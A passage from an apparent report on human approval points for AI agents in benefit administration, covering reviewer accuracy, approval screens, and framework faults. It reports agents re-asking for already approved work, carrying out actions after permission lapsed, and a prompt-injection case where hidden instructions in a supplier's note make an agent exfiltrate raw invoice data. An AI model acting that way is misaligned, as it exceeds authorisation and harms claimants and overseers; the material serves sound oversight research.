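Good safeguards can lower the level as well. If a department scores at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would then fall from 56% to 48%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. The department would no longer need a human to make the decision because it had taken other precautions, such as keeping an audit trail, which may not catch a mistake in time. Public Services and Procurement Canada received a 15% deduction for one system, which went from 54 points to 46 and ended up in Level II.

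Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it rewards ignorance on questions about risk. An office that didn't know how long a mistaken suspension lasts would look safer than one that knew it could last for months.

Assessing a whole system also works better for older software with one job than for an agent with many tools. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a program that helps sort employment insurance work put it in Level I, which requires no human involvement. That seems reasonable for deciding which claims staff should handle first. The benefit agent also sorts files, but it can suspend payments. If the office gave the whole agent one level, it would either require a person to approve harmless actions or allow adverse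 ones without approval. It would do better to assess each type of action separately.

### Approving one action, a sample or a policy

At most approval points, a person decides whether to approve a single action. Only this arrangement gives someone a chance to notice that the cleaner's payslip is for the wrong month. It requires one review per action, and even a good reviewer may miss a pattern that shows up only across many files.

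For large batches, the office could check a random sample before releasing the rest. Suppose the agent has drafted 10,000 letters, of which 4% are wrong, and a caseworker who catches 60% of errors reads 50 of them. The chance that she finds at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or about 70%. If she reads 200, the chance is over 99%. If she finds an error, she has to stop the batch, because correcting only the letters she caught would still let hundreds of wrong ones go out.

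Samples are much worse at finding rare errors. If a mistake affects one claimant in 500, the same caseworker has only about a 21% chance of finding it in a sample of 200. The office could include more claimants with irregular wages or several employers, whose files are more likely to go wrong. But a sample mainly measures how well the agent is working and doesn't protect the people whose letters nobody read, so it is a poor substitute for having a person approve each suspension.

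A third option is to approve a policy for a class of actions. An official might allow the agent to send a particular reminder to every claimant whose payslips are seven days late, up to 500 a day until the end of June. The policy should exclude known exceptions, such as people in hospital, and the official should first test it on old cases where she knows the correct result. Australia's disability insurance law similarly requires the chief executive to publish fixed rules before a program applies them.

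Approving a class of actions together can be worth the cost even if approving each one individually isn't. If testing the reminder policy costs $2,000 and covers 10,000 letters, it costs 20 cents a letter, compared with $15 for each individual review. The test can catch a confusing template or an unlawful deadline, but not an old address in the cleaner's file. An error in the policy will reach every claimant it covers, so the official should spend far longer on this approval than on a single letter.

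An office can combine these methods. The benefit office might approve its suspension rules as a policy, test them on a sample of past cases, and still have a caseworker approve each suspension. It should not count the policy as approval of the cleaner's suspension, because the person who approved the policy has not seen her payslips.

### The case for fewer approvals

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should rely much less on human approval of individual cases. Officials would instead give agents measurable goals, such as deciding routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explaining each decision in plain language. Another goal might be to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing planning and climate rules. Civil servants would handle exceptions, oversee high-value decisions and adjust the goals. Lead author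 Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

They mainly argue that slow procedures also do harm. Someone waiting for a business licence can't open her shop, and someone waiting for a first benefit payment may have nothing to live on. They also argue that agents can reduce corruption, because officials have fewer chances to abuse their discretion if the system logs every decision. They ask whether human review sometimes becomes an "unnecessary overhead", and whether an office that insists on human review should have to justify it.

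The office should probably remove human review for favourable and trivial actions. A review that costs $19.80 and prevents 48 cents of harm takes money from something more useful, such as having a caseworker read payslips properly. But the office should have to justify removing review for adverse actions. An agent that decides 10,000 claims with 97% accuracy gets 300 wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether those 300 people receive slightly too much money or none at all.

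The proposal also relies on agents to escalate the most complex or novel cases. The cleaner's case looks simple because one wage figure is exactly twice the other. An agent might misread it with high confidence and so not escalate it. The office should therefore base its approval requirements on the type of action, which ordinary software can recognise. It can also let the agent ask for help in other cases, but these requests should not replace the required approvals.

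Ilves and colleagues also ask, without endorsing the idea, whether the right to a human should come with longer waits or a cost, to prevent overuse. A fee would be hardest on the people who need the right most, such as someone whose income support has just stopped. The first version of their paper leaves AI safety and ethics outside its scope, so it gives little help in deciding which approvals to keep.

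### Who watches the agent between approvals

Fewer approvals are safer if someone keeps watching what the agent does. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, investigated whether public bodies are ready to do this. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency about how their organisations oversee digital projects.

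The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams approached these units when they started something new, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally stopped once a unit had approved the work. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

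Relations between project teams and the oversight units were often adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before asking for approval. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams, where oversight staff helped run the project, reported better results.

The study concerns approvals of whole projects, so it is most relevant to an office that approves a policy for a class of actions. Such an office might approve its agent's reminder letters in April and not review them again until it wants a new feature. If employers began reporting wages differently in June, the agent could start sending incorrect letters without triggering a review.

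Schmitz and colleagues recommend continuous oversight by the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. A benefits caseworker is more likely than a cybersecurity officer to notice that many cleaners have suddenly failed to send payslips. But caseworkers who depend on an agent may come to see cases as it presents them, which is one reason for keeping some oversight elsewhere. The researchers also want oversight screens to reflect the work and language of the staff who use them, since technical measures mean little to most of these staff.

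Six interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, even in Germany. The researchers found all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector, so the officials' agencies may be better prepared than most. Still, the officials reported that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and tended to see overseeing imperfect tools as another burden.

The benefit office could give its policy approvals an expiry date and name a caseworker who can pause the agent. Each week, she would review complaints, overrides and unusual changes in the number of letters or suspensions. The office should subtract the hours this takes from the hours it saves by having fewer approvals.

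## How well human reviewers catch wrong actions

The debt-notice example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of an agent's wrong proposals. A real office might do much better or much worse, partly because of automation bias. If the benefit agent wrongly proposes suspending the cleaner's payment and a caseworker agrees without opening the payslips, she makes an error of commission, meaning she follows wrong advice. If she misses a problem because the agent didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission. Requiring approval for each action mainly guards against errors of commission, because an underpayment the agent doesn't detect produces no proposal to review.

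Frequent requests make careless approval more likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files, and human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A caseworker may not be able to switch on automatic approval, but clicking "approve" every time has the same effect.

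### Mistakes from earlier steps

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a wrong action if the request contains no sign of the mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files and the file name is ordinary. The user could discover the problem only by finding out what went into the file.

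The cleaner's case could go wrong in a similar way without an attacker. If the agent sent its letter to her old address, it would correctly state in its request to suspend her payment that no payslips had arrived. The caseworker would discover the mistake only by comparing the address on the letter with the latest one in the file, and the request gives the caseworker no reason to do so.

### An experiment with four approval screens

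In a November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen would help people catch wrong actions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half the actions were legitimate and half broke a restriction the user had set. Some violations were visible in the request, while others depended on earlier steps.

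The plain prompt briefly described the action, and the detailed prompt added the exact contents of the tool request. The complete log also showed the user's original instruction and all earlier events in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this was allowed.

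| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Complete log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the plain prompt approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Giving reviewers the complete log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. The consequence screen reduced them by another 8.3 points, but this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study is therefore good evidence for showing reviewers the earlier steps, but much weaker evidence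 for any particular way of arranging them.

Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate actions. They refused 10 out of 120 with the plain prompt and 17 with the consequence screen. The consequence screen didn't help them catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 out of 30 of these with it, the same number as with the log. The cleaner's suspension may be a case of this kind, because an old address led to a missing reply, which led to the proposal.

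The volunteers were not caseworkers, and no real person lost anything if they made a mistake. On average, half the requests they saw contained an unsafe action, which gave them reason to be suspicious. In an office where 4% of proposals are wrong, a caseworker who has just approved 50 correct ones will probably check the next one less carefully.

### How the screen changes the value of a review

These results give two of the numbers in the approval formula, the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch and the share of correct actions that they block. The next table keeps the other invented figures for debt notices, including a 4% error rate and $2,000 of harm from each wrong notice.

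| Screen | Wrong actions caught | Correct actions blocked | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review | Harm at which a review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | $36.00 | $19.00 | $1,056 |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | $45.33 | $19.80 | $874 |
| Complete log | 67.5% | 12.5% | $54.00 | $21.00 | $778 |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | $60.67 | $21.80 | $719 |

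Reviewing debt notices is worthwhile with all four screens. For an action that does $900 of harm when it is wrong, a review with the complete log is worthwhile because it prevents $24.30 of harm and costs $21, but a review with the plain prompt prevents only $16.20 and costs $19. An office that used the plain prompt might decide that human approval was a waste of money, when showing its staff the earlier steps would have made it worthwhile.

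Reviewers in a real office would probably catch a smaller share of wrong actions, because wrong actions were so common in the experiment. If caseworkers with the plain prompt caught fewer than about a quarter of wrong debt notices, reviewing debt notices would cost more than it saved.

A consequence screen also needs software that can work out an action's consequences. The volunteers saw correct statements, so Hossain and colleagues separately tested a monitor that tracks which data an agent used to create each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It detected 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 63.8% of them when it received just part of the agent's activity record. Benefit offices could face the same problem because they often run old programs with incomplete logs. A caseworker might then trust a reassuring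 but partial statement more than she would trust a raw log.

### Evidence from caseworkers and officials

Caseworkers know the rules of their field, which might help them notice bad advice more often than volunteers do. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people with benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked without help and got 49% right on average. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with every question, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

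Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group. But caseworkers could hardly tell good advice from bad. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. On easy questions, which most of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many of these caseworkers would presumably have answered correctly without a suggestion.

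Caseworkers also rejected correct advice. Even when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Warning them to be more sceptical might therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others. The experiment may make caseworkers look worse than they are, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up, whereas someone reviewing a suspension can open the file. The caseworkers also advise applicants and don't decide claims.

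*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result from a US county's child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult a score for some families that predicted, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would end up in foster care, but they were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of cases overall.

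The social workers' notes suggest that the score, which was based on past records, helped them pay attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. They didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

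These teams had advantages that a caseworker reviewing an agent's proposals often lacks. They discussed each case together, they had information the algorithm didn't have, and they received a number instead of a finished recommendation. The benefit office could copy some of this by having two people discuss the difficult suspensions.

Earlier experiments in the Netherlands also suggest that automation bias isn't inevitable. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither pattern.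 It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, an earlier experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explanations did not affect their trust. In the benefit office, a caseworker who already suspects cleaners of hiding wages may approve the suspension for that reason, and a clear explanation from the agent might not change her mind. The office should therefore compare how often its reviewers approve adverse actions against different groups.

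### The case against relying on reviewers

The most influential criticism of human oversight predates today's AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility.

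Descriptions of government systems still present human judgment as a safeguard against errors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports decisions about benefits. The paper calls the entry's emphasis on caseworkers' discretion a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since a caseworker who misses an error may wrongly deny someone a benefit.

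Green proposes instead that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and then get public approval. The newer studies don't support quite so much pessimism about reviewers. Officials in the child protection trial used an algorithm well under good conditions, though professionals in the Los Angeles experiment did badly without those conditions. An agency can't tell which result to expect unless it tests its own reviewers, so Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable.

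### What makes a review meaningful

A caseworker needs the right evidence to catch a wrong suspension. In the cleaner's case, she needs to see the payslips, the cleaner's reply and the address on the agent's letter, not just the agent's summary.

Reviewers also need time. Green told the Financial Times that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. An office can estimate how much time they need. If it takes 12 minutes to open the documents and compare two months of wages, a caseworker can review 30 suspensions in six hours. If the office gives her 150 in that time, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and will have to approve most of them without a proper check.

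Competence depends partly on knowing the benefit rules, but experience alone may not be enough. In the Los Angeles experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Training should probably include real mistakes the agent has made, such as treating late wages as extra income, so that caseworkers know what to look for.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result, which is also part of the EU AI Act's oversight duty. If a caseworker has to ask her manager before refusing a suspension, or gets a worse appraisal for slowing the queue, she will probably refuse fewer.

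### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia's aged-care assessors can have the evidence and competence to recognise a wrong result but lack the power to correct it. The Integrated Assessment Tool sets the funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it isn't an AI agent.

In early guidance, the department promised assessors that they could override the algorithm, but the government removed that power before the tool went live, according to Liao, a writer for Aged Care Guide. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget and that it took effect on 1 November 2025. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the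 algorithm.

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, had already given the government's answer in February 2026, when he told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because it relies on what assessors record first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae is right that assessors influence the result. But if an assessor records everything accurately and the rules still give someone too little care, she could raise the funding herself only by exaggerating the person's needs. An office could allow overrides and keep most of the consistency of fixed rules by requiring written reasons for each override.

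The government later made a partial concession. After the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with Labor voting against it, Rae promised a separate oversight mechanism, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). In August, Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill, Aged Care Insite reported.

On 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors still couldn't change results they considered clinically inappropriate. The route for "clearly incorrect" results, which existed by September, had evidently not given them that power. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but someone in ordinary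 circumstances with a wrong result might not qualify. A Senate committee wants to go further and change the law so that assessors can override the tool (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

### What override rates and response times reveal

An office might try to check its reviewers by counting how often they refuse the agent's proposals. In the terms of the approval formula, this override rate is

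override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 4% of the agent's proposals are wrong. A careful caseworker who rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the correct ones has an override rate of 12%. A colleague who rejects 12% of proposals at random has the same override rate but catches only 12% of the wrong ones.

The override rate may not change when the system gets worse. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. An override rate near zero over thousands of cases is more informative, because it suggests that reviewers aren't checking or can't refuse, unless the agent is almost perfect. A sudden change in the rate, or a large gap between two caseworkers with similar files, is also a good reason to look at the decisions behind it.

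Response times have similar limits. Caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 seconds without them, although their average accuracy differed by 21 percentage points between the two conditions. In the approval experiment, people took longer with the complete log than with the consequence screen and did no better. Very short times are still useful, since nobody can read three payslips in four seconds, but a long time might only mean that the caseworker left the file open during a break.

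A low number of formal reviews is also weak evidence that a system works. The Australian government has defended the aged-care tool by citing its low review rate, but HelloCare (2026) reports that people in the sector dispute what the rate shows. Liao reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 came from people without standing to request a review. As with the disability insurance appeals, these figures don't show how often the results were wrong for people who didn't request a review.

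An office can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It could take old cases with known answers, add the kinds of mistakes the agent makes, and mix these cases into a caseworker's queue. The software would be set so that nothing the caseworker approves in them reaches a claimant. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. Some of the errors should start several steps before the caseworker's review, such as a letter sent to an old address, because these are easy to miss.

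The office should also have a second caseworker recheck a random sample of approved actions, with more time and without seeing the agent's recommendation. Using the figures above for the careful caseworker, about 1.8% of the actions she approves are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine mistakes, some of which the second caseworker would probably miss.

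## Whether the software carries out an approval or a refusal

The caseworker may catch the mistake and refuse to suspend the cleaner's payment, but the cleaner keeps her income only if the software acts on the refusal.

After an approval decision, the software must stop work that was refused and finish work that was approved. The second duty is easy to neglect because people tend to think of approval as a way to prevent actions. If the office has suspended the cleaner's payment by mistake and a caseworker approves restoring it, the cleaner gets no money until the software carries out that approval.

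Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested both duties in a November audit. They count a refusal as obeyed only if the refused action never happens after the decision, even if the action is later reversed. They count an approval as carried out if every approved action that is still possible, and whose conditions still hold, finishes within a set number of turns. A system has to pass both tests because it could pass the first by never acting and the second by always acting.

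The researchers looked for three ways software can fail to carry out a person's decision. The model may fail to request the action that the person approved. The harness, which runs the model's requests, may pause for an answer and then fail to resume properly. Or the workflow, the fixed series of steps around the agent, may send the answer down the wrong path. The tests used simulated shops and banks, along with publicly shared business workflows, not government systems. They show how these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in public offices.

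### Models that leave approved work unfinished

Three models each handled 100 customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each case ran twice from the same starting records, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers scored the runs by the changes in the shop's records, not by the model's own report.

| Model | Approved tasks completed | Refused actions performed |
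|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and performed none of the refused actions. With 100 refusals per model, observing no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. Some of the seven unfinished tasks reflected reasonable caution. In one, the model found that an exchange would change the price and asked for confirmation. In another, it cancelled one order, then asked again about a second cancellation that had already been approved.

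In the benefit office, a caseworker might approve both restoring the cleaner's payment and paying her for the month she missed. If the agent restores the payment but asks again on a Friday evening for approval to pay the missed month, that money is delayed until Monday.

In a larger set of 3,300 approved runs, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%. In 450 of these runs, the model also received a running list of what a person had approved and what was still to do, and it finished the work every time. The models did nearly as well on the same tasks without the list, so the improvement could be chance. Still, a list is easy to add, and ordinary software could use it to warn a caseworker about unfinished work.

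### Programs that pause and resume badly

Developers often build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that includes the harness. Deng and colleagues found a serious fault in one called CrewAI. When an agent had split its work into parallel branches and paused for approval, the framework saved the reviewer's answer but sometimes didn't return to the approved step. It stopped all 672 refused actions but failed to carry out 336 of the 672 approved ones. When the researchers repaired a copy of the code, it carried out all 672 approved actions. The runs repeated 42 retail tasks under different conditions, so the 50% failure rate doesn't predict how many approvals an office would lose.

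This fault would be hard to notice in a benefit office. The cleaner's file would show that a caseworker had approved restoring her payment, and staff would tell anyone who rang on her behalf that the office had dealt with it.

Google's framework lost approvals in another way. In three tasks, an agent proposed two cancellations and the reviewer approved both. Both went ahead if the approvals arrived separately, but only one did if they arrived in a single reply, whichever of the three models the agent used. A caseworker who approves two actions and submits the approvals together could therefore have only one of them carried out.

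A pause for approval may also hold back less than the reviewer thinks. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request held back one action while another in the same step went ahead and finished before the reviewer could answer, so a refusal came too late to stop it. For example, the benefit agent might propose suspending the payment and, in the same step, send a letter announcing the suspension. If the caseworker refuses, the cleaner still receives a letter saying her money has stopped.

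The fault occurs only when the model requests both actions at once. Khan found that models did so in up to 14% of runs on tasks written to make it possible, but on more natural tasks they made their changes one at a time, so the fault may go unnoticed through months of normal use. Khan also found that LangGraph, a widely used framework, repeats a step from the beginning when it resumes. If the agent had already lowered a payment by 40 euros in that step, it would lower the payment by another 40 euros unless the payment system detected the repeat.

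### Workflows that ignore the answer

For the third part of the audit, Deng and colleagues took 100 public workflows made with n8n, a tool for connecting software into automatic sequences. They could compare the effects of approving and refusing in 59 of them. In 55, a refusal stopped the action. The other four acted anyway. Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed the correct path for a refusal but then wrote "Approved" in the record.

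An inspector who checked only whether each workflow had an approval step would have passed all four. In the benefit office, the equivalent failure would be a suspension that goes ahead after the caseworker refuses it, because the workflow continues after any answer, including a refusal.

A developer can easily let a refused action go ahead by mistake. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval* documentation, declining a request doesn't stop the workflow. The step finishes successfully and records the answer as a no, and the developer has to make the later steps check it. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes an approval step in which a language model can interpret the reviewer's typed comment and choose the outcome. The model might treat a comment such as "fine once we have February's payslip" as an approval. Separate yes and no buttons are safer for adverse actions.

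An instruction to stop can also miss part of an older system that uses no AI agent. On 4 July 2024, the head of Australia's employment department decided to pause cancellations of unemployment payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the system then automatically cancelled payments for another 45 people when it should not have. It did so under a different section of the law, under which cancellations continued until 24 September. An office that stops an adverse action has to find every way its software can take that action.

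### Stale approvals

Software can also carry out an approval when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, it might suspend the cleaner's payment even though her payslips have arrived since the approval.

Deng and colleagues tested whether software respects the conditions of an approval, using simulated banking tools in a framework called Agno. A reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained afterwards. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment went through, so the transfer no longer met the condition. The transfer went ahead anyway in all four test cases with each of the three models. The researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, so the results are better evidence about the framework than about the models.

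In a related test, the reviewer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. The withdrawal arrived as ordinary text, and the framework carried out the old approval before processing the message. A caseworker who typed "don't suspend her yet" into a chat window could also be too late. Caseworkers need a control that cancels the stored approval directly.

A better model helps only if its input shows that an approval, or a fact the approval depended on, has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks in which such a change happened partway through. For two of the models, the table shows how many of 36 runs they completed with an unauthorised action.

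| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal of the change | 25 | 30 |
| A tool for looking up the current status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |

In some of the silent runs, the model had no way to find out about the change. Where it could, Sonnet looked up the status after the change in only 12 of 36 runs, and GPT in 34. An office shouldn't rely on the model to do this, so software outside the model should check the approval at the moment of action. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for such software, the system records a person's approval and then evaluates the action again under the current rules and facts, instead of letting the approval trigger the action directly.

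The recheck has to happen in the same operation as the change to the record. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) changed database records while an agent's action was waiting. When they forced a change between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

They also compared three methods of deciding when to block an action. Blocking it after any change in the system stopped every harmless case, and blocking it after any change to the same record stopped 80% of them. Checking only the conditions that made the action safe stopped no harmless cases. All three methods prevented every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered, but checking the conditions alone missed all five hazards that the list left out.

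The benefit office should probably accept some unnecessary delays when it suspends a payment. Any change to the cleaner's file, even a new phone number, could send the request back to the caseworker, because waiting another day does the office little harm. A narrower check is better when the office restores a payment, since each unnecessary block keeps money from someone who needs it.

### Tying an approval to one action

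A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't record what Alice approved or what she had seen. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with the exact item, the evidence shown to the reviewer and the version of the policy in force. A separate program holds the only credential for the final action and refuses any request that doesn't match the stored approval. For the cleaner, the approval would cover suspending one month's payment from 1 May, on the evidence in her file that morning, so the agent couldn't use it to suspend June's payment or her neighbour's.

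The design fails if the agent can get the credential some other way. The researchers tested it on synthetic plans and records of past work, so they haven't shown how well it would work in a busy office. But agent products already in use have had the problem it addresses. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, in three of these products. In 12, the product did something the approval hadn't covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it.

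Even a correctly matched request can change more than the reviewer expected. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who approves marking an invoice as paid, when the database also automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the changes in a temporary state, compares them with the approval and cancels all of them if they differ. It also allows each approval to be used only once. On 206 public test tasks, it allowed every correct action and blocked every incorrect one that the researchers tried.

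The benefit office could use this method to discover that suspending income support also makes an older program stop the cleaner's housing supplement. The method works best inside a database that can hold changes before making them final, and it can't recall a letter that has already been sent.

Exact approvals could also prevent some human mistakes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding* (2026) examined 135 approved sanctions at the US Social Security Administration, which withholds people's benefits for conduct such as making false statements. For 47 of them, staff had stopped benefits for the wrong months, for the wrong length of time or before the right to appeal had expired. Employees type the dates into systems that don't block incorrect months. Software that copied the dates from a checked approval would avoid many of these errors,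 though it would also copy any wrong date the check had missed.

### When nobody answers

If a caseworker is ill and a request goes unread, what happens next depends on a setting that the office may never have looked at. Elastic's approval step fails after 24 hours by default. n8n's *Wait* describes an optional time limit after which the workflow resumes automatically, so an unanswered request to suspend the cleaner's payment could end in a suspension unless a later step checks for approval. CrewAI lets developers choose what a blank reply means. One of its examples treats it as a request for revision, and another as approval.

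The office should decide this separately for each action. A sensible principle is that it never takes money from a claimant just because no one has responded. The Social Security Administration already does something similar with overpayments. If a person asks it to reconsider or waive a debt, it delays recovery until it has decided, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

In the cleaner's case, an unanswered request to suspend her payment would expire after, say, two working days, and the agent would have to read her file again before making a new one. A request to restore her payment should not expire, because that would leave her without income. It could pass to a second caseworker after one day and take effect after three if nobody had refused it. The office would occasionally pay someone it shouldn't have, but that usually does less harm than withholding money someone is owed.

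### Testing both answers

Before the agent handles real cases, the office can run the same invented case through a copy of its systems several times, changing only the caseworker's answer and what happens next.

| Caseworker's answer | What happens next | Correct payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the suspension | Nothing unusual | Unchanged |
| Approves the suspension | Nothing unusual | One month suspended and nothing else changed |
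| Approves the suspension | Payslips arrive before the system acts | Unchanged |
| Approves the suspension, then withdraws | The system resumes | Unchanged |
| Approves restoring the payment and paying arrears in one reply | The system restarts | Both entries, once each |
| Doesn't answer a request to suspend | The time limit passes | Unchanged |

The tester has to check the payment system itself, since the screen may show "refused" even when the workflow went ahead. She also has to work out what the correct record is from the caseworker's latest decision. Santos-Grueiro found that a standard benchmark gave full marks to agents that changed customers' orders after losing permission, because it compared the final database only with the original task. The office should repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates the model, the framework or the workflow, since any of these updates can break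 an approval point that previously worked.

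## What a person must be told, and what must be kept, to challenge a decision

Software that passes all these tests will still carry out a caseworker's mistakes. If the caseworker wrongly approves suspending the cleaner's payment, the cleaner is the person most likely to notice, because she knows her employer paid February's wages late. But she can point this out only if she learns that the suspension depended on her March wages.

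A right of appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. If the cleaner doesn't know about the tax figure, she might spend her appeal explaining that she needs the money for rent. If she doesn't know that an AI agent compared her wages, she might assume that an official has already considered her circumstances and decide not to appeal.

She may also need to know what the agent left out. In Kerry Thornhill's hypothetical case about the US tax agency's pilot, the agent's summary omits an employer's letter, and the notice states only that the taxpayer's response did not resolve the concern. Contestability notes that the taxpayer may not know to ask about the letter. If she sends it again, the agent may leave it out again.

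### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the agent's request for payslips went to the cleaner's old address, no reply came, and a caseworker approved a one-month suspension. The office now writes to her current address. The details below are invented, including the law. A bad notice might read:

> Following a review, we have suspended your income support. The information you gave us does not match our records. If you disagree, please contact us.

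All of this is true, but the cleaner can't tell which information the office means, how long the suspension will last or when she has to object. A good notice is longer:

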